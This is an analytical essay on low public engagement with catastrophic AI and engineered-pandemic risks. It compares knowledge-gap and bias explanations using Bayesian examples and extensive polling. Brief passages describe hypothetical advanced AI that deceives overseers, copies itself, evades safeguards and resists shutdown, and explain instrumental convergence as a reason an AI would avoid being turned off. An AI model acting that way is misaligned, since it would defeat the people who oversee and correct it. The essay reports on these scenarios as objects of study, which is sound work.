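# Why the public engages little with catastrophic technology risks: missing knowledge or bias?

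## What is low public engagement, and what are the two explanations for it?

A catastrophic technology risk is the chance that a technology, by accident or misuse, kills a large share of humanity or does comparable lasting harm. The gravest are existential risks, in which humanity could die out or permanently lose its prospects. Much of the discussion is about advanced artificial intelligence (AI) and the engineering of pathogens. Few members of the public study these risks, rank them high among public problems or do anything about them.

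Low public engagement with catastrophic technology risks has two common explanations. One is that people lack the specialised knowledge to see the danger. The other is that their judgement is biased, because they reason poorly about rare events or don't want the danger to be real. Which explanation is right matters in practice, because a clear lecture could persuade someone who has never heard the argument but might not change the mind of someone who has heard it and was unconcerned.

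### Two dangers and their disputed odds

An engineered pandemic could start by accident or by attack. A laboratory might alter a respiratory virus to spread more easily between people, and a technician might catch it and go home before she has symptoms. Or someone with the same skills might release such a virus on purpose. Biosecurity is the effort to prevent both. Biologists call the laboratory work gain-of-function research, a broad term for experiments that give an organism new or stronger properties; the dispute is about experiments that make pathogens more transmissible or more deadly. For scale, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks* (Yudkowsky, 2006) puts the death toll of the 1918 influenza, which was not engineered, at 25 to 50 million and that of the Second World War at 60 million.

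Loss of control over advanced AI has no such historical case for comparison. In this scenario, a system able to act by itself for long stretches would pursue something its makers did not intend and be capable enough to keep them from stopping it. Such a system might deceive its overseers, copy itself, evade safeguards and resist attempts to shut it down, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). AI development could also move faster than people can follow if AI systems take over improving AI. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that calls this a real risk. The worry about loss of control concerns future systems. The 2026 International AI Safety Report judged the systems of its day incapable of causing it, as Scribner notes in *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026).

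Specialists disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is improbable, though writers often describe both dangers as "low probability, high impact". In a 2023 survey, 1,321 AI researchers estimated the probability that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 5% and the mean was 16.2%, with the middle 90% of answers ranging from 0% to 70% (Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from prominent individuals that are even further apart, from below 0.01% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to 99.9% for the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy.

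In September 2026, a senior researcher at the AI company Anthropic put the chance that AI kills everyone above 10%. Reports such as CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* brought the figure to a wide audience. Shendruk (2026) objected in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that no data support such estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, would partly agree. He puts the chance at 10% to 20% himself, but told CNN, in an interview that Scribner quotes, that anyone who offers such an estimate is making a wild guess.

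A guess is equally poor evidence that the risk is high or that it is low, so we cannot assume a low probability when explaining why the public engages little. An account of how people mishandle one-in-a-million events does not apply to an event with a one-in-ten chance.

Even a small probability can matter if the loss is large enough. Suppose that some danger has a 0.1% chance each year of killing all 8 billion people alive:

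0.001 × 8,000,000,000 = 8,000,000 expected deaths a year

The figure is an average of a 999 in 1,000 chance that nobody dies that year and a 1 in 1,000 chance that everybody does. Still, at this rate the expected toll passes that of the Second World War within eight years, and the chance that the catastrophe happens within a century is about 9.5%. Not everyone accepts that people should weigh risks by multiplying the probability by the number of deaths, but anyone who does cannot dismiss a danger just because it is improbable.

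### Four levels of engagement

Engagement runs all the way from having heard of a risk to acting on it, and "low engagement" can mean a shortage at any of four levels:

- Awareness: a person can name or recognise the risk. The best measure is a question that does not mention it, for example one about what could kill a very large number of people this century.
- Concern: she says, when asked, that the risk is worrying or likely.
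- Salience: how high she ranks the issue among all public problems.
- Action: what she does about it, such as voting on it, giving money or writing to a politician.

Many people are concerned about AI, but they rank other problems higher. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports a September poll in which about two-thirds of respondents saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025), which aims to get the public to press for AI regulation, puts concern about loss of control at around 60% across various polls. But it also draws on a survey of about 2,000 people in each of five countries, who ranked the use of AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment. There was also no mass movement around the issue.

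So an explanation that works at one level may fail at another. Never having heard of a risk explains a person's lack of awareness and, through that, everything else. It does not explain why a man tells a pollster that AI might end humanity and then ranks unemployment higher. He already has the basic idea, but he may not believe that the danger is close or that anything he does would matter, even if he is thoroughly alarmed. Believing that one citizen changes nothing explains inaction well enough, but not why someone has never come across gain-of-function research.

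Polls that measure concern also have a limitation. Pollsters have to name a danger to ask about it, which gives respondents some awareness they may not have had before.

### Missing knowledge, cognitive bias and motivated bias

The knowledge-gap explanation is that people engage little because they lack facts, concepts or arguments that specialists have. They could be missing a fact, such as how often laboratories have accidents, or an argument, such as why a capable AI system might resist shutdown whatever its goal. Some of this knowledge is hard to supply. For example, a detailed account of how to make a virus deadlier would be an information hazard, meaning true information whose spread could help someone cause harm.

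This explanation is closely related to the deficit model, the assumption in science communication that public attitudes differ from experts' because the public knows less. The model has a bad reputation, and Nerlich (2017) quotes a description of it as paternalistic. But Sturgis and Allum (2004), in *Science in society*, found that knowledge clearly matters for attitudes to science, so the model's reputation alone is not a good reason to reject the explanation.

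A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgement that occurs regardless of what a person wants to believe. Yudkowsky traces these errors to heuristics, which are mental shortcuts that give good approximate answers in many cases but fail in predictable ways. One heuristic is to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind, and nobody can recall an example of human extinction.

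A motivated bias is a distortion of judgement or attention that serves a wish, an interest or a group loyalty. Kahan (2016), in *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1*, describes how people unknowingly fit their assessment of the facts to a goal other than finding out what is true, such as thinking well of themselves or keeping their standing among people who share their values. An engineer whose salary depends on AI could have such a motive, as could a parent who cannot bear the thought of a catastrophe.

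### Three people who look alike

A simple model of belief shows how the explanations differ and why they are hard to tell apart. Bayes' theorem, the rule of probability for revising a belief on new evidence, can be put this way:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds express what a person believes before seeing the evidence, and the posterior odds express what she should believe after seeing it. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing this evidence if the danger is real, divided by the probability of seeing it if the danger is not real.

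Suppose people initially think some danger has a 0.1% chance of being real, which is odds of 1 to 999. (This number is only illustrative.) A research group then publishes test results that are 20 times more likely if the danger is real than if it isn't. The odds become 20 to 999, which is a probability of 20/1,019, or just under 2%.

Person A never sees the results. Person B reads them but treats them as only 1.2 times likelier if the danger is real than if it isn't, because nothing like it has happened in her lifetime. Person C also reads them and discounts them just as heavily, because she distrusts the group that published them.

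| | Likelihood ratio applied | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Someone who gives the results full weight | 20 | 1.96% |
| Person A, who never meets them | none | 0.10% |
| Person B, who underrates them | 1.2 | 0.12% |
| Person C, who distrusts the source | 1.2 | 0.12% |

If a pollster asks whether the danger is likely, A, B and C all answer no. The person who gave the results full weight also answers no, since she is still 98% sure there is no danger.

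Person A has a knowledge gap. Person B has a cognitive bias, provided that twenty really is the right ratio. Person C is harder to place. Say that an honest group would publish such results 80% of the time if the danger were real and 4% of the time if it were not, which is where the ratio of twenty comes from. C thinks there is a one-in-five chance that this group is honest. Otherwise, she believes, it would publish the same alarming results whatever the facts. For her the ratio is

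(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 1) ÷ (0.2 × 0.04 + 0.8 × 1) = 0.96 ÷ 0.808 ≈ 1.2

C's arithmetic is correct whatever her reason for settling on one in five. If the group has a record of false alarms, she is reasoning well, and neither missing knowledge nor bias describes her. If she settled on that figure because the conclusion would be bad for her business, or because the people she admires dislike the group, her bias is motivated. Lois, Tsakas and Riedl (2023), in *Motivated reasoning or biased prior impressions*, designed two experiments around this ambiguity. Participants could learn from evidence, round by round, which partisan source to believe, so anyone who merely started with a poor impression of a source could correct it.

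Bayes' theorem determines how to use a likelihood ratio but, as Kahan points out, not where the ratio comes from. Person B might have derived hers from her prior belief, reasoning that the danger is absurd and so the tests must be flawed. That is confirmation bias, and someone who reasons this way will never correct a mistaken belief. But to call B biased is to claim that a ratio of twenty is right and 1.2 is wrong. Estimates of car accidents could be checked against records, but there are no records of human extinctions, so the claim has to rest on the content of the evidence, which is what B and the specialists disagree about. Yudkowsky, who suspects that people underestimate extinction risks, warns those who share his suspicion to show the factual error first, because if there is none, the psychology does not matter.

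The model also covers only part of engagement. Awareness depends on whether the evidence reaches a person, and concern corresponds roughly to her posterior. But salience also depends on what else competes for her attention, and action also depends on whether she thinks her effort would make a difference. Raising Person A's estimate from 0.1% to 2% could leave both salience and action unchanged.

### How the predictions differ

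Since one poll cannot separate A, B and C, a researcher might measure beliefs before and after giving people the evidence. Kahan uses an example with six imaginary people to show that this can mislead too. Three Democrats and three Republicans read the same study supporting human-caused global warming, and all six give it a likelihood ratio of 3. Daphne, a Democrat, goes from 33% to 60%. Rita, a Republican who began at 1%, goes to 3%. Ron and Rose, also Republicans, had read the study before the experiment and already taken it into account, so their beliefs do not change. Averaged by party, the gap in belief grows from 38 percentage points to about 55, which looks like partisan bias even though none of the six is biased.

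A better approach is to ask what else would be true if each explanation were correct.

| | If knowledge is missing | If a cognitive bias is at work | If a motivated bias is at work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed people | More concerned than others, and closer to agreement | Little more concerned, unless their training corrects the particular error | Divided by what they stand to lose; skill may widen the division |
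| Effect of information | Large on first contact, small on repetition | Small for bare facts, larger if a new presentation gets round the error | Depends on who delivers it and what accepting it would cost |
| Differences between groups | Shrink once people know the same things | Follow experience and skill with numbers, not wishes | Follow interests and loyalties, and persist at equal knowledge |

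The entries on information follow from the model. Reading the test results for the first time should multiply A's odds by twenty, and reading a second copy should change nothing, as with Ron and Rose. Each independent set of results multiplies B's odds by only 1.2, so she would need about seventeen sets to move as far as one should have moved her. But a vivid comparison that contains no new evidence might move her a good deal, though it should not move someone who has already weighed the facts correctly.

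More alarming publications from the group C distrusts would not persuade her. On her own assumptions, two have a combined ratio of about 1.16, slightly below the 1.19 of a single publication, because a second alarm makes it more likely that the group raises alarms whatever the facts. The same results from a group she trusts would have the full ratio of twenty, but her response would depend on why she distrusts the first group. If her distrust is based on that group's record, she should accept the results from the second. If it comes from what she wishes were true, she will probably find something wrong with the second group as well.

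In *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017) tested two similar explanations for public disagreement, poor comprehension of science and the protection of group identity. They gave 1,111 American adults a small table of results that is easy to misread, because the right answer requires comparing ratios instead of picking out the largest number. Some participants were told the results came from a trial of a skin cream, and others were told the same numbers came from a study of a ban on carrying concealed handguns. If poor comprehension were behind political disagreement, the most numerate participants should have disagreed least. They did substantially better than everyone else on the skin cream, but on the gun ban their answers split along political lines, more widely than those of the less numerate.

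That result may not apply to pandemics or AI. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts ever become signs of group membership. For example, Americans do not divide by party over whether antibiotics work. When a belief does not signal group membership, a motivated bias has to come from a personal wish or interest, so we would expect to find it among people with something to lose, whatever their party.

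A more direct test changes the consequences of accepting a conclusion without changing the evidence for it. In one experiment that Kahan recounts, people with pro-market sympathies rated the evidence for global warming as much stronger after they had read about geoengineering, a technological remedy that would spare industry new limits on emissions. Whether a remedy exists is not evidence about whether the planet is warming, so neither missing facts about the climate nor an unmotivated error of judgement explains the change. *The Fake News Effect*, from the *American Economic Journal: Microeconomics*, tests for motivated reasoning in a different way. Each participant heard from a source that her median estimate was too high or too low. By definition she thought the two equally likely, so a Bayesian would learn nothing about the source's honesty from either message. If she trusted one message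 more than the other, something other than Bayesian reasoning must explain the difference. The results pointed to politically motivated reasoning.

Comparisons between informed people and the general public are hard to interpret. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm event by 2050, against 35% for the general public. A knowledge gap could explain that difference, but so could self-selection, if people who already worry about AI are more likely to become experts on it. Superforecasters, who are chosen for their record of accurate prediction rather than an interest in AI, gave 70%, which counts somewhat against self-selection. But these forecasters mostly had infrastructure failures and cyberattacks in mind. Kauk notes that superforecasters and domain experts differ roughly tenfold on existential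 risk, so there is no single informed view to compare with the public's.

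## How much does the public engage with AI and biological risks?

Most Americans say they are worried about AI when pollsters ask about it, but few bring it up themselves. There is so little polling on engineered pandemics that it is hard to say whether the same is true of them.

### Awareness: who names AI without a prompt

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that wants the public to know more about such dangers, has asked Americans the same open question four times. Participants list the three events they think most likely to cause human extinction within the next 100 years, in order of probability. The Observatory counts someone as aware if AI is anywhere on the list, and it accepts "robots" and "computers" but not "technology". With about 300 respondents, the margins of error (calculated here from that number) are wide.

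| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±3 points |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±4 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4 points |
| Undated, probably 2026 | 24% | ±5 points |

The Observatory gave no date for the last survey, but it probably dates from 2026, because the Observatory began work in 2021 and described itself as more than five years old when it published the result. People may have answered before or after the AI warnings of September 2026.

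The rise from 12% to 15% is small enough to be chance, but the rise from 7% to 24% is not. The percentages themselves are less certain than the trend. The Observatory recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and its regular users may well hear more about AI than most people do. Some participants also contradicted themselves or didn't take every question seriously. The Observatory calls the method rough and doesn't consider the 24% very meaningful on its own.

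The figure could also be too low. Participants must list three events, so someone who knows the argument about AI but thinks nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic are all more likely to cause human extinction would leave AI out and be counted as unaware. The Observatory replied that hardly anyone has three other serious worries about extinction. But participants have to fill the list even if they don't take the events seriously, and British adults who answered a very similar question named climate change, nuclear weapons and pandemics far more often than AI.

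Listing AI as an option did not always lead many people to choose it. When the polling company YouGov (2023) asked Britons in 2016 to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction, only 5% chose robots or AI. The share rose by ten points in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and public warnings from people in the field. YouGov's *Public attitudes on artificial intelligence tend to be neutral to pessimistic*, from that autumn, still found that only 18% of Britons said their first thought about AI concerned humanity's survival, while 50% thought first of everyday matters such as jobs.

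Search data, which do not depend on the wording of poll questions, also suggest that the public engages little with AI risks. Trippenbach and colleagues found that searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low through 2025, despite several widely reported warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until August 2025, when the press covered suicides linked to AI chatbots.

### Concern: most people worry when asked

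In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a national poll of US adults published on 30 September, 73% were very concerned (38%) or somewhat concerned (35%) that future AI systems could threaten human survival, while 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

Quinnipiac also found that 52% of people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% worried more about autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Those 73% therefore don't necessarily fear that AI will escape human control. Someone who imagines a terrorist designing a virus with AI's help could be very concerned about human survival without ever having thought about a system that resists shutdown.

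Of the same respondents, 45% had no trust at all in the leaders of AI companies, 29% didn't have much, and 3% had a lot. Yet most don't seem to dismiss those leaders' warnings, unlike Person C, who dismissed evidence from a group she distrusted. In the Politico poll that The Express Tribune reports, about half of respondents thought that AI leaders who warn of human extinction genuinely believe it, and 26% thought the warnings were marketing.

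Politico's pollster, Public First, surveyed 2,064 US adults online from 13 to 15 September. Of these, 17% thought it "almost certain" that advanced AI could destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also reports that most Americans worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In an October poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the pace was about right and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026).

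A September YouGov article was headlined *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*. YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI*, from October, reports that half of Britons still use AI every week and that their concerns are especially about privacy and trust.

#### How the wording moves the answer

Some older polls show how much these figures depend on the question. YouGov's December 2025 poll asked Britons about a threat to humanity, while its March 2026 poll asked Americans about "a technology", without specifying AI. MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* reports a late 2024 survey of 1,110 US adults. Jain (2026), in *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, discusses a poll of 3,008 registered US voters that the magazine *The Argument* ran from 29 May to 3 June 2026.

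| What people were agreeing to | Country and date | Share | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI could pose a threat to humanity | Britain, December 2025 | 75% | YouGov |
| Concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | US, September 2026 | 73% | Quinnipiac University |
| At least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity | US, September 2026 | 63% | The Express Tribune |
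| Concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | US, March 2026 | 41% | YouGov |
| Concerned that AI will cause the end of the human race | US, late 2024 | 36% | MarketingProfs |
| Likely that humanity will go extinct because of AI | US, May to June 2026 | 27% | Jain |

The polls also differ in date, country and method, so the differences in the table may not all come from wording. But rising concern over time can't explain the whole pattern, because the highest figure is one of the oldest. The obvious difference between the questions is "could" versus "will". Someone who thinks there is a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe can truthfully say she is concerned that AI could threaten human survival and also deny that extinction is likely. The median estimate among AI researchers in 2023 was 5%, so a typical researcher could be among the 73% but not the 27%.

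YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* (September 2026) found that 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned about AI causing the end of humanity, a division that did not exist in 2023. Both figures are well below the 73% that Quinnipiac reported for the whole population in a poll published the same month.

The choice of cut-off matters as well. The Politico poll's 63% falls to 37% without the people who saw only a moderate risk.

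Answers about likelihood are somewhat suspect even when the question is strictly worded. In 2023 YouGov asked Americans about nine possible causes of human extinction, and 44% called AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, while 62% said the same of an act of God and 25% of an alien invasion. When the Existential Risk Observatory asked participants for the probability of extinction, many gave a number, sometimes a high one, even though they did not see AI as an existential risk at all. So some of the 27% who told *The Argument* that AI extinction was likely may have formed the opinion on the spot.

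People's views on AI policy depend on the options a poll offers. When Politico's pollster asked people to choose between pausing and continuing development, 48% preferred a pause and 31% wanted to continue. Quinnipiac offered four options, including slowing down, which 47% chose. Only 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Support for rules in general depends much less on the options offered. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86% would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slows development, and only 9% were opposed.

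### Salience: few people put AI near the top

The polls above asked people about AI without making them choose between it and other priorities. In the AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same about protecting the workforce, and majorities said the same about limiting environmental harm and growing the economy.

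In the June 2025 survey of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland, people ranked AI below war and unemployment. The survey may understate how much AI matters to them, because ranking forces them to choose between concerns that can overlap. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that the public sees AI as one part of a set of economic and social pressures, not as a problem in its own right. If so, a woman who expects software to take her job could well rank unemployment above AI.

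Gallup's *Most Important Problem* series is longer and more recent. Gallup asks US adults "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?" and they answer in their own words. In July, fewer than 0.5% of a random sample of 1,200 adults interviewed by telephone gave an answer in the category closest to AI, "advancement of computers/technology" (Gallup, 2026). The share was 1% in August and September. In September, 30% named the government or poor leadership, 13% the cost of living and 10% immigration.

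The 1% figure doesn't prove indifference. Unemployment, crime and the environment (including climate change) also got 1% each in September, and that wouldn't show that Americans don't care about crime. The question measures what is foremost in people's minds, and a few subjects dominate the answers.

Gizmodo's *Americans Recognize AI as a Wealth Inequality Machine, Pollster Finds* reports that AI is a bigger election issue for voters than guns, climate change or abortion, according to the polling firm Blue Rose Research. This is compatible with Gallup's September figures, in which none of those three is above 1%, so AI could rank above all of them and still be far from the top.

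The most informative poll is the one in *The Argument*, because it measured concern and salience in the same people. In it, 27% of voters thought AI was likely to wipe out humanity, and 6% listed AI among their top two issues. Since 25% did the first but not the second, about 2% did both. So roughly 7% of the voters who expected extinction (2 in 27) ranked AI in their top two, compared with roughly 5% of everyone else (4 in 73). The published percentages are rounded, so a difference of a point or two means nothing. In this poll, voters who expected AI to wipe out humanity were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading issue.

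The same arithmetic suggests that about two-thirds of the voters who ranked AI highly did not expect extinction. They most likely ranked it highly because they worried about jobs. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, report that young Americans are increasingly concerned about AI and worry that it will take jobs. Ron Theusch, a truck driver, told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was self-driving trucks replacing drivers like him.

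### What the warnings of September 2026 changed

In September 2026, the month of the Anthropic researcher's widely reported estimate, Anthropic head Dario Amodei, OpenAI head Sam Altman and Elon Musk all called for slower development of advanced AI. There is little evidence that these warnings produced the 73% in the Quinnipiac poll.

To isolate the warnings' effect, we would need answers to the same question from shortly before and shortly after them. Quinnipiac's question on whether AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives comes close. In March, 55% expected more harm, 11 points more than in April 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). In late September it was 53%. So opinion of AI worsened in the year before March and hardly changed over the period of the warnings. The comparison is imperfect because a warning about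 extinction doesn't give people a reason to expect more harm in their day-to-day lives.

Other polls found widespread unease before September. In Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* (2026), half of Americans said they were worried about AI in August, and 59% wanted strict regulation. The share who were angry about it had grown from 19% in late 2024 to 30%. In Britain, 75% were already concerned about a threat to humanity nine months before the warnings. YouGov published its article on growing British worry in the week of the warnings, so the growth could reflect either an immediate effect or a trend already under way.

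The warnings seem to have changed what pollsters ask. Politico, CBS and Quinnipiac all published polls on AI harming or destroying humanity within about two weeks of one another. Some of the apparent surge in concern may therefore come from pollsters asking about the risk more often.

Gallup's September survey, where the figure stayed at 1%, is the nearest thing to a ranking of salience after the warnings, but it is a weak test of whether salience rose. Gallup began interviewing on 1 September, and its September surveys from 2023 to 2025 ended between the 15th and the 23rd, so many people probably answered before most of the news. In a sample of 1,200, 1% is also only about a dozen people, so a modest rise would be easy to miss.

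The low salience of AI in September could also change by next year. Jain compares AI with abortion, where polls gave little sign of how badly overturning *Roe v. Wade* would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court did so in 2022, ending the constitutional right to abortion in the United States. In the same discussion, his colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worried that the public wouldn't make AI a priority without a crisis.

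### Biological risks: a few polls, mostly about something else

The most direct recent poll is about bioterrorism. *Less Than 1 in 10 Say the US Is Fully Prepared* (Lucas, 2026) reports a survey of 800 registered US voters, conducted from 18 to 23 March, with a margin of error of about 3.5 points. Of these voters, 29% were extremely concerned about a biological attack, compared with 37% for terrorism in general, 35% for the spread of nuclear weapons and 34% for cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Only 9% thought the country was extremely prepared for a biological threat, and about a third thought it was not prepared at all.

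These numbers may be high estimates. The sponsor, Defend Forgotten America, is an advocacy group that used the results to call for federal action. At the time, the United States was in conflict with Iran, and there was public talk of Iranian sleeper cells. Bioterrorism was compared only with other security threats, so we can't tell how it would have ranked against the cost of living.

Even so, the poll shows the same gap between approval and priority as the polls on AI. Among all respondents, 86% favoured more federal investment in preparing for biological threats, and 41% strongly favoured it, but only 52% called it a top or high priority. In September, fewer than 0.5% of respondents to Gallup's open question, which doesn't suggest any answers, named "cancer/diseases/viruses", and 1% named terrorism.

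None of this measures concern about an engineered pandemic that kills a large share of humanity. Voters who fear a biological attack may be picturing anthrax in an envelope, which would not threaten civilisation, and Britons who list pandemics among the likely causes of extinction may be thinking of a worse version of covid-19 that comes from a bat. People could give either answer without ever having considered that someone could build a pathogen worse than anything in nature.

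There is even less data on laboratory accidents. Pollsters have often asked whether covid-19 came from a laboratory, but a person can be sure that it did without ever thinking about future accidents. Biological risks have no equivalent of the Observatory's series on AI, so we cannot tell whether awareness of engineered pandemics is rising. A useful survey would ask people who name a pandemic unprompted how they think it would begin, and would separate natural origins, accidents and attacks, which existing polls combine.

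### A different puzzle for each risk

Many Americans are now concerned about AI. Around a quarter think of it unprompted when they consider how humanity might end, and well over half are worried once a pollster mentions it, at least if the wording is mild. But this worry has little effect on people's priorities, even among voters who say that AI will probably wipe out humanity. Either people know something is wrong but lack the facts that would make it urgent, or some bias keeps the belief from affecting their choices as it normally would, or they never believed it as firmly as they told the pollster.

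Most people may not even know about the risk of engineered pandemics. People readily think of pandemics and are uneasy about biological attacks, but nobody has established how many of them know that a laboratory could produce something far worse than covid-19.

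## What knowledge is missing, and are those who have it more concerned?

Under the knowledge-gap explanation, people can reasonably reject the argument that advanced AI or an engineered virus could kill a large share of humanity, because the argument has several steps and they may be missing one. For example, someone who has heard that AI might escape human control, but not why a machine would resist shutdown, will probably assume that somebody would turn it off. That assumption is sensible given what they know, and it would explain why their concern about AI doesn't make it a priority for them.

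Gaps in knowledge also compound. Suppose the argument requires three pieces of knowledge and a third of the public has each. If the pieces were distributed independently, only 1 person in 27 would have all three. In practice, people who have one piece are more likely to have the others, so the share would be larger, but it couldn't exceed a third.

Disagreement among AI specialists seems to me the best reason to expect knowledge to matter more for AI risk than for smoking. People accept that many things are dangerous without following the argument. Hardly any smoker has read the epidemiology of lung cancer, but smokers can take the conclusion on trust because doctors agree about it. AI specialists disagree so widely that a layperson who wants to defer to them first has to choose among them, and for that she needs some grasp of the arguments.

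### The kinds of knowledge involved

Some of the missing knowledge is technical. One example is instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals. An AI system trying to cure a disease and one trying to make money would both have a reason to avoid shutdown, because neither could finish its task if it were turned off.

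The equivalent for pathogens is enhanced transmissibility, meaning a genetic change lets a microbe spread more easily between hosts. Bird flu occasionally infects people but does not spread efficiently between them. In two 2012 studies, researchers modified the H5N1 strain until it could travel through the air between ferrets, whose respiratory systems are similar to ours. GAO, which audits the government for the US Congress, describes these experiments in its review *High Risk Research* (2026).

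Many Americans say they know little about gain-of-function research. In Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,060 likely US voters from 10 to 12 May, 15% said they were very familiar with it, 23% somewhat familiar, 26% not very familiar and 29% not at all familiar, and 8% were not sure. Respondents rated their own familiarity, and the poll was about covid-19 and Anthony Fauci, the former head of the government's infectious disease institute. Some of the 15% may know the phrase from political arguments without knowing what the experiments involve.

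The next question defined the research in one sentence and asked whether Fauci had told the truth about government funding for it. 79% of respondents had an opinion. Only 38% had claimed to be even somewhat familiar with the research, so at least 41% of all respondents gave an opinion based on little more than the pollster's definition. Having an opinion about gain-of-function research is therefore poor evidence that someone understands the risk.

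People also seem not to connect AI with engineered pandemics. Respondents to Seismic Foundation's *On the Razor's Edge* (2025), the five-country survey in which people ranked AI below war and unemployment, expected AI to bring the greatest benefit in biosecurity and pandemic prevention. Those with high incomes were especially optimistic. Brent and McKelvey (2025), however, argued in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* that existing AI models could already guide a motivated user towards developing a biological weapon.

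The contrast may be partly a result of how broad the category is. "Biosecurity and pandemic prevention" covers both stopping an attacker and coping with the next covid-19, and most respondents were probably thinking of vaccines. They could be right to be optimistic about those. But AI could both speed up the search for a treatment and help someone make the disease, so respondents' optimism about treatments doesn't prove that they are unaware of the danger.

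Knowing how fast a technology is progressing matters because people have little reason to act now on a danger fifty years away. Someone who tried a chatbot once, found it unreliable and never went back may still be judging AI by that experience. Public First's *What does the public think about AI?* (2025), a US survey, concluded that AI was continuing to develop faster than Americans expected.

Yet there is evidence that the public expected very fast progress. In *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey*, which uses data from 2023, the median US adult expected artificial general intelligence in 2 years and superintelligence in 5. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites two surveys of AI researchers whose median dates for AI matching or exceeding humans were 2060 and 2061. Laypeople therefore expected powerful AI to arrive decades earlier than the researchers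 did. I wouldn't rely heavily on this comparison, because respondents may have understood "general intelligence" as something only a little better than the chatbots they already used. Still, it is hard to attribute the public's low engagement to a belief that AI is progressing slowly.

Another kind of knowledge concerns who is managing the risk, or failing to. Someone who believes that a regulator inspects every AI model before release has good reason to leave the matter to the regulator, provided that the belief is true. For biological risks involving AI, participants in an expert discussion summarised by the Federation of American Scientists (2026) said that responsibilities were fragmented across agencies, jurisdictions and companies, while much of the innovation happened outside government. They were also confident that layered defences could reduce the risk today. These include safeguards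 on AI models, screening of orders for synthetic DNA, monitoring, and preparation for an outbreak that gets through.

For AI more generally, people know most about the failures they can see. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2026), in *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks*, gave 960 US participants scenarios based on real incidents, such as a chatbot inventing facts. Participants widely recognised faults visible in a chatbot's output but often missed those that began with the developer's choices about data, design and release. Few of the scenarios resemble a catastrophe, but a company would have to get these overlooked choices right to prevent one.

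### Why some knowledge never reaches the public

Some of the missing knowledge is an information hazard. In 2001 researchers engineered a strain of mousepox, a disease of mice, that could defeat vaccines and existing immunity. GAO recounts the fear that terrorists might use the same techniques on smallpox. A full account of how to do this would also be the most convincing evidence that an engineered pandemic is feasible. The public therefore has to take much of the evidence on trust, which is especially hard for someone like Person C, who distrusted the group that published the alarming results.

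Information hazards explain only part of the gap, though. GAO explains in a public document that a laboratory can make a virus spread more easily. The 29% of voters who were not at all familiar with gain-of-function research could learn the essentials in a few minutes without learning anything of use to a terrorist.

Other information is withheld for weaker reasons. The US Department of Health and Human Services and its agencies review proposed pathogen experiments, and GAO found that they share details of these reviews within the government but often not with the public. Between December 2017 and June 2024, the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the department's main research funder, supported roughly 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving certain dangerous agents and toxins. Agencies had told the White House about the risks of such projects and the measures to contain them.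 Food and Drug Administration officials told GAO that they didn't publish this information because nobody required them to.

The department's website states that NIH has referred four projects since 2018 for the special review that covers enhanced pathogens with pandemic potential. Researchers changed three of the projects to make them acceptable, and the fourth received no funding. GAO wants the department to publish the outcomes of reviews, the steps taken to reduce risk and the total number of high-risk projects, where security allows. The department neither agreed nor disagreed with this proposal.

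The missing information would not necessarily make people more worried. A reader might be alarmed to learn that there were hundreds of projects, but reassured to learn that reviewers examined each one and turned some down. The knowledge-gap explanation tends to rest on the assumption that whatever the public doesn't know is frightening, and there is no particular reason to think this is true of risk reviews.

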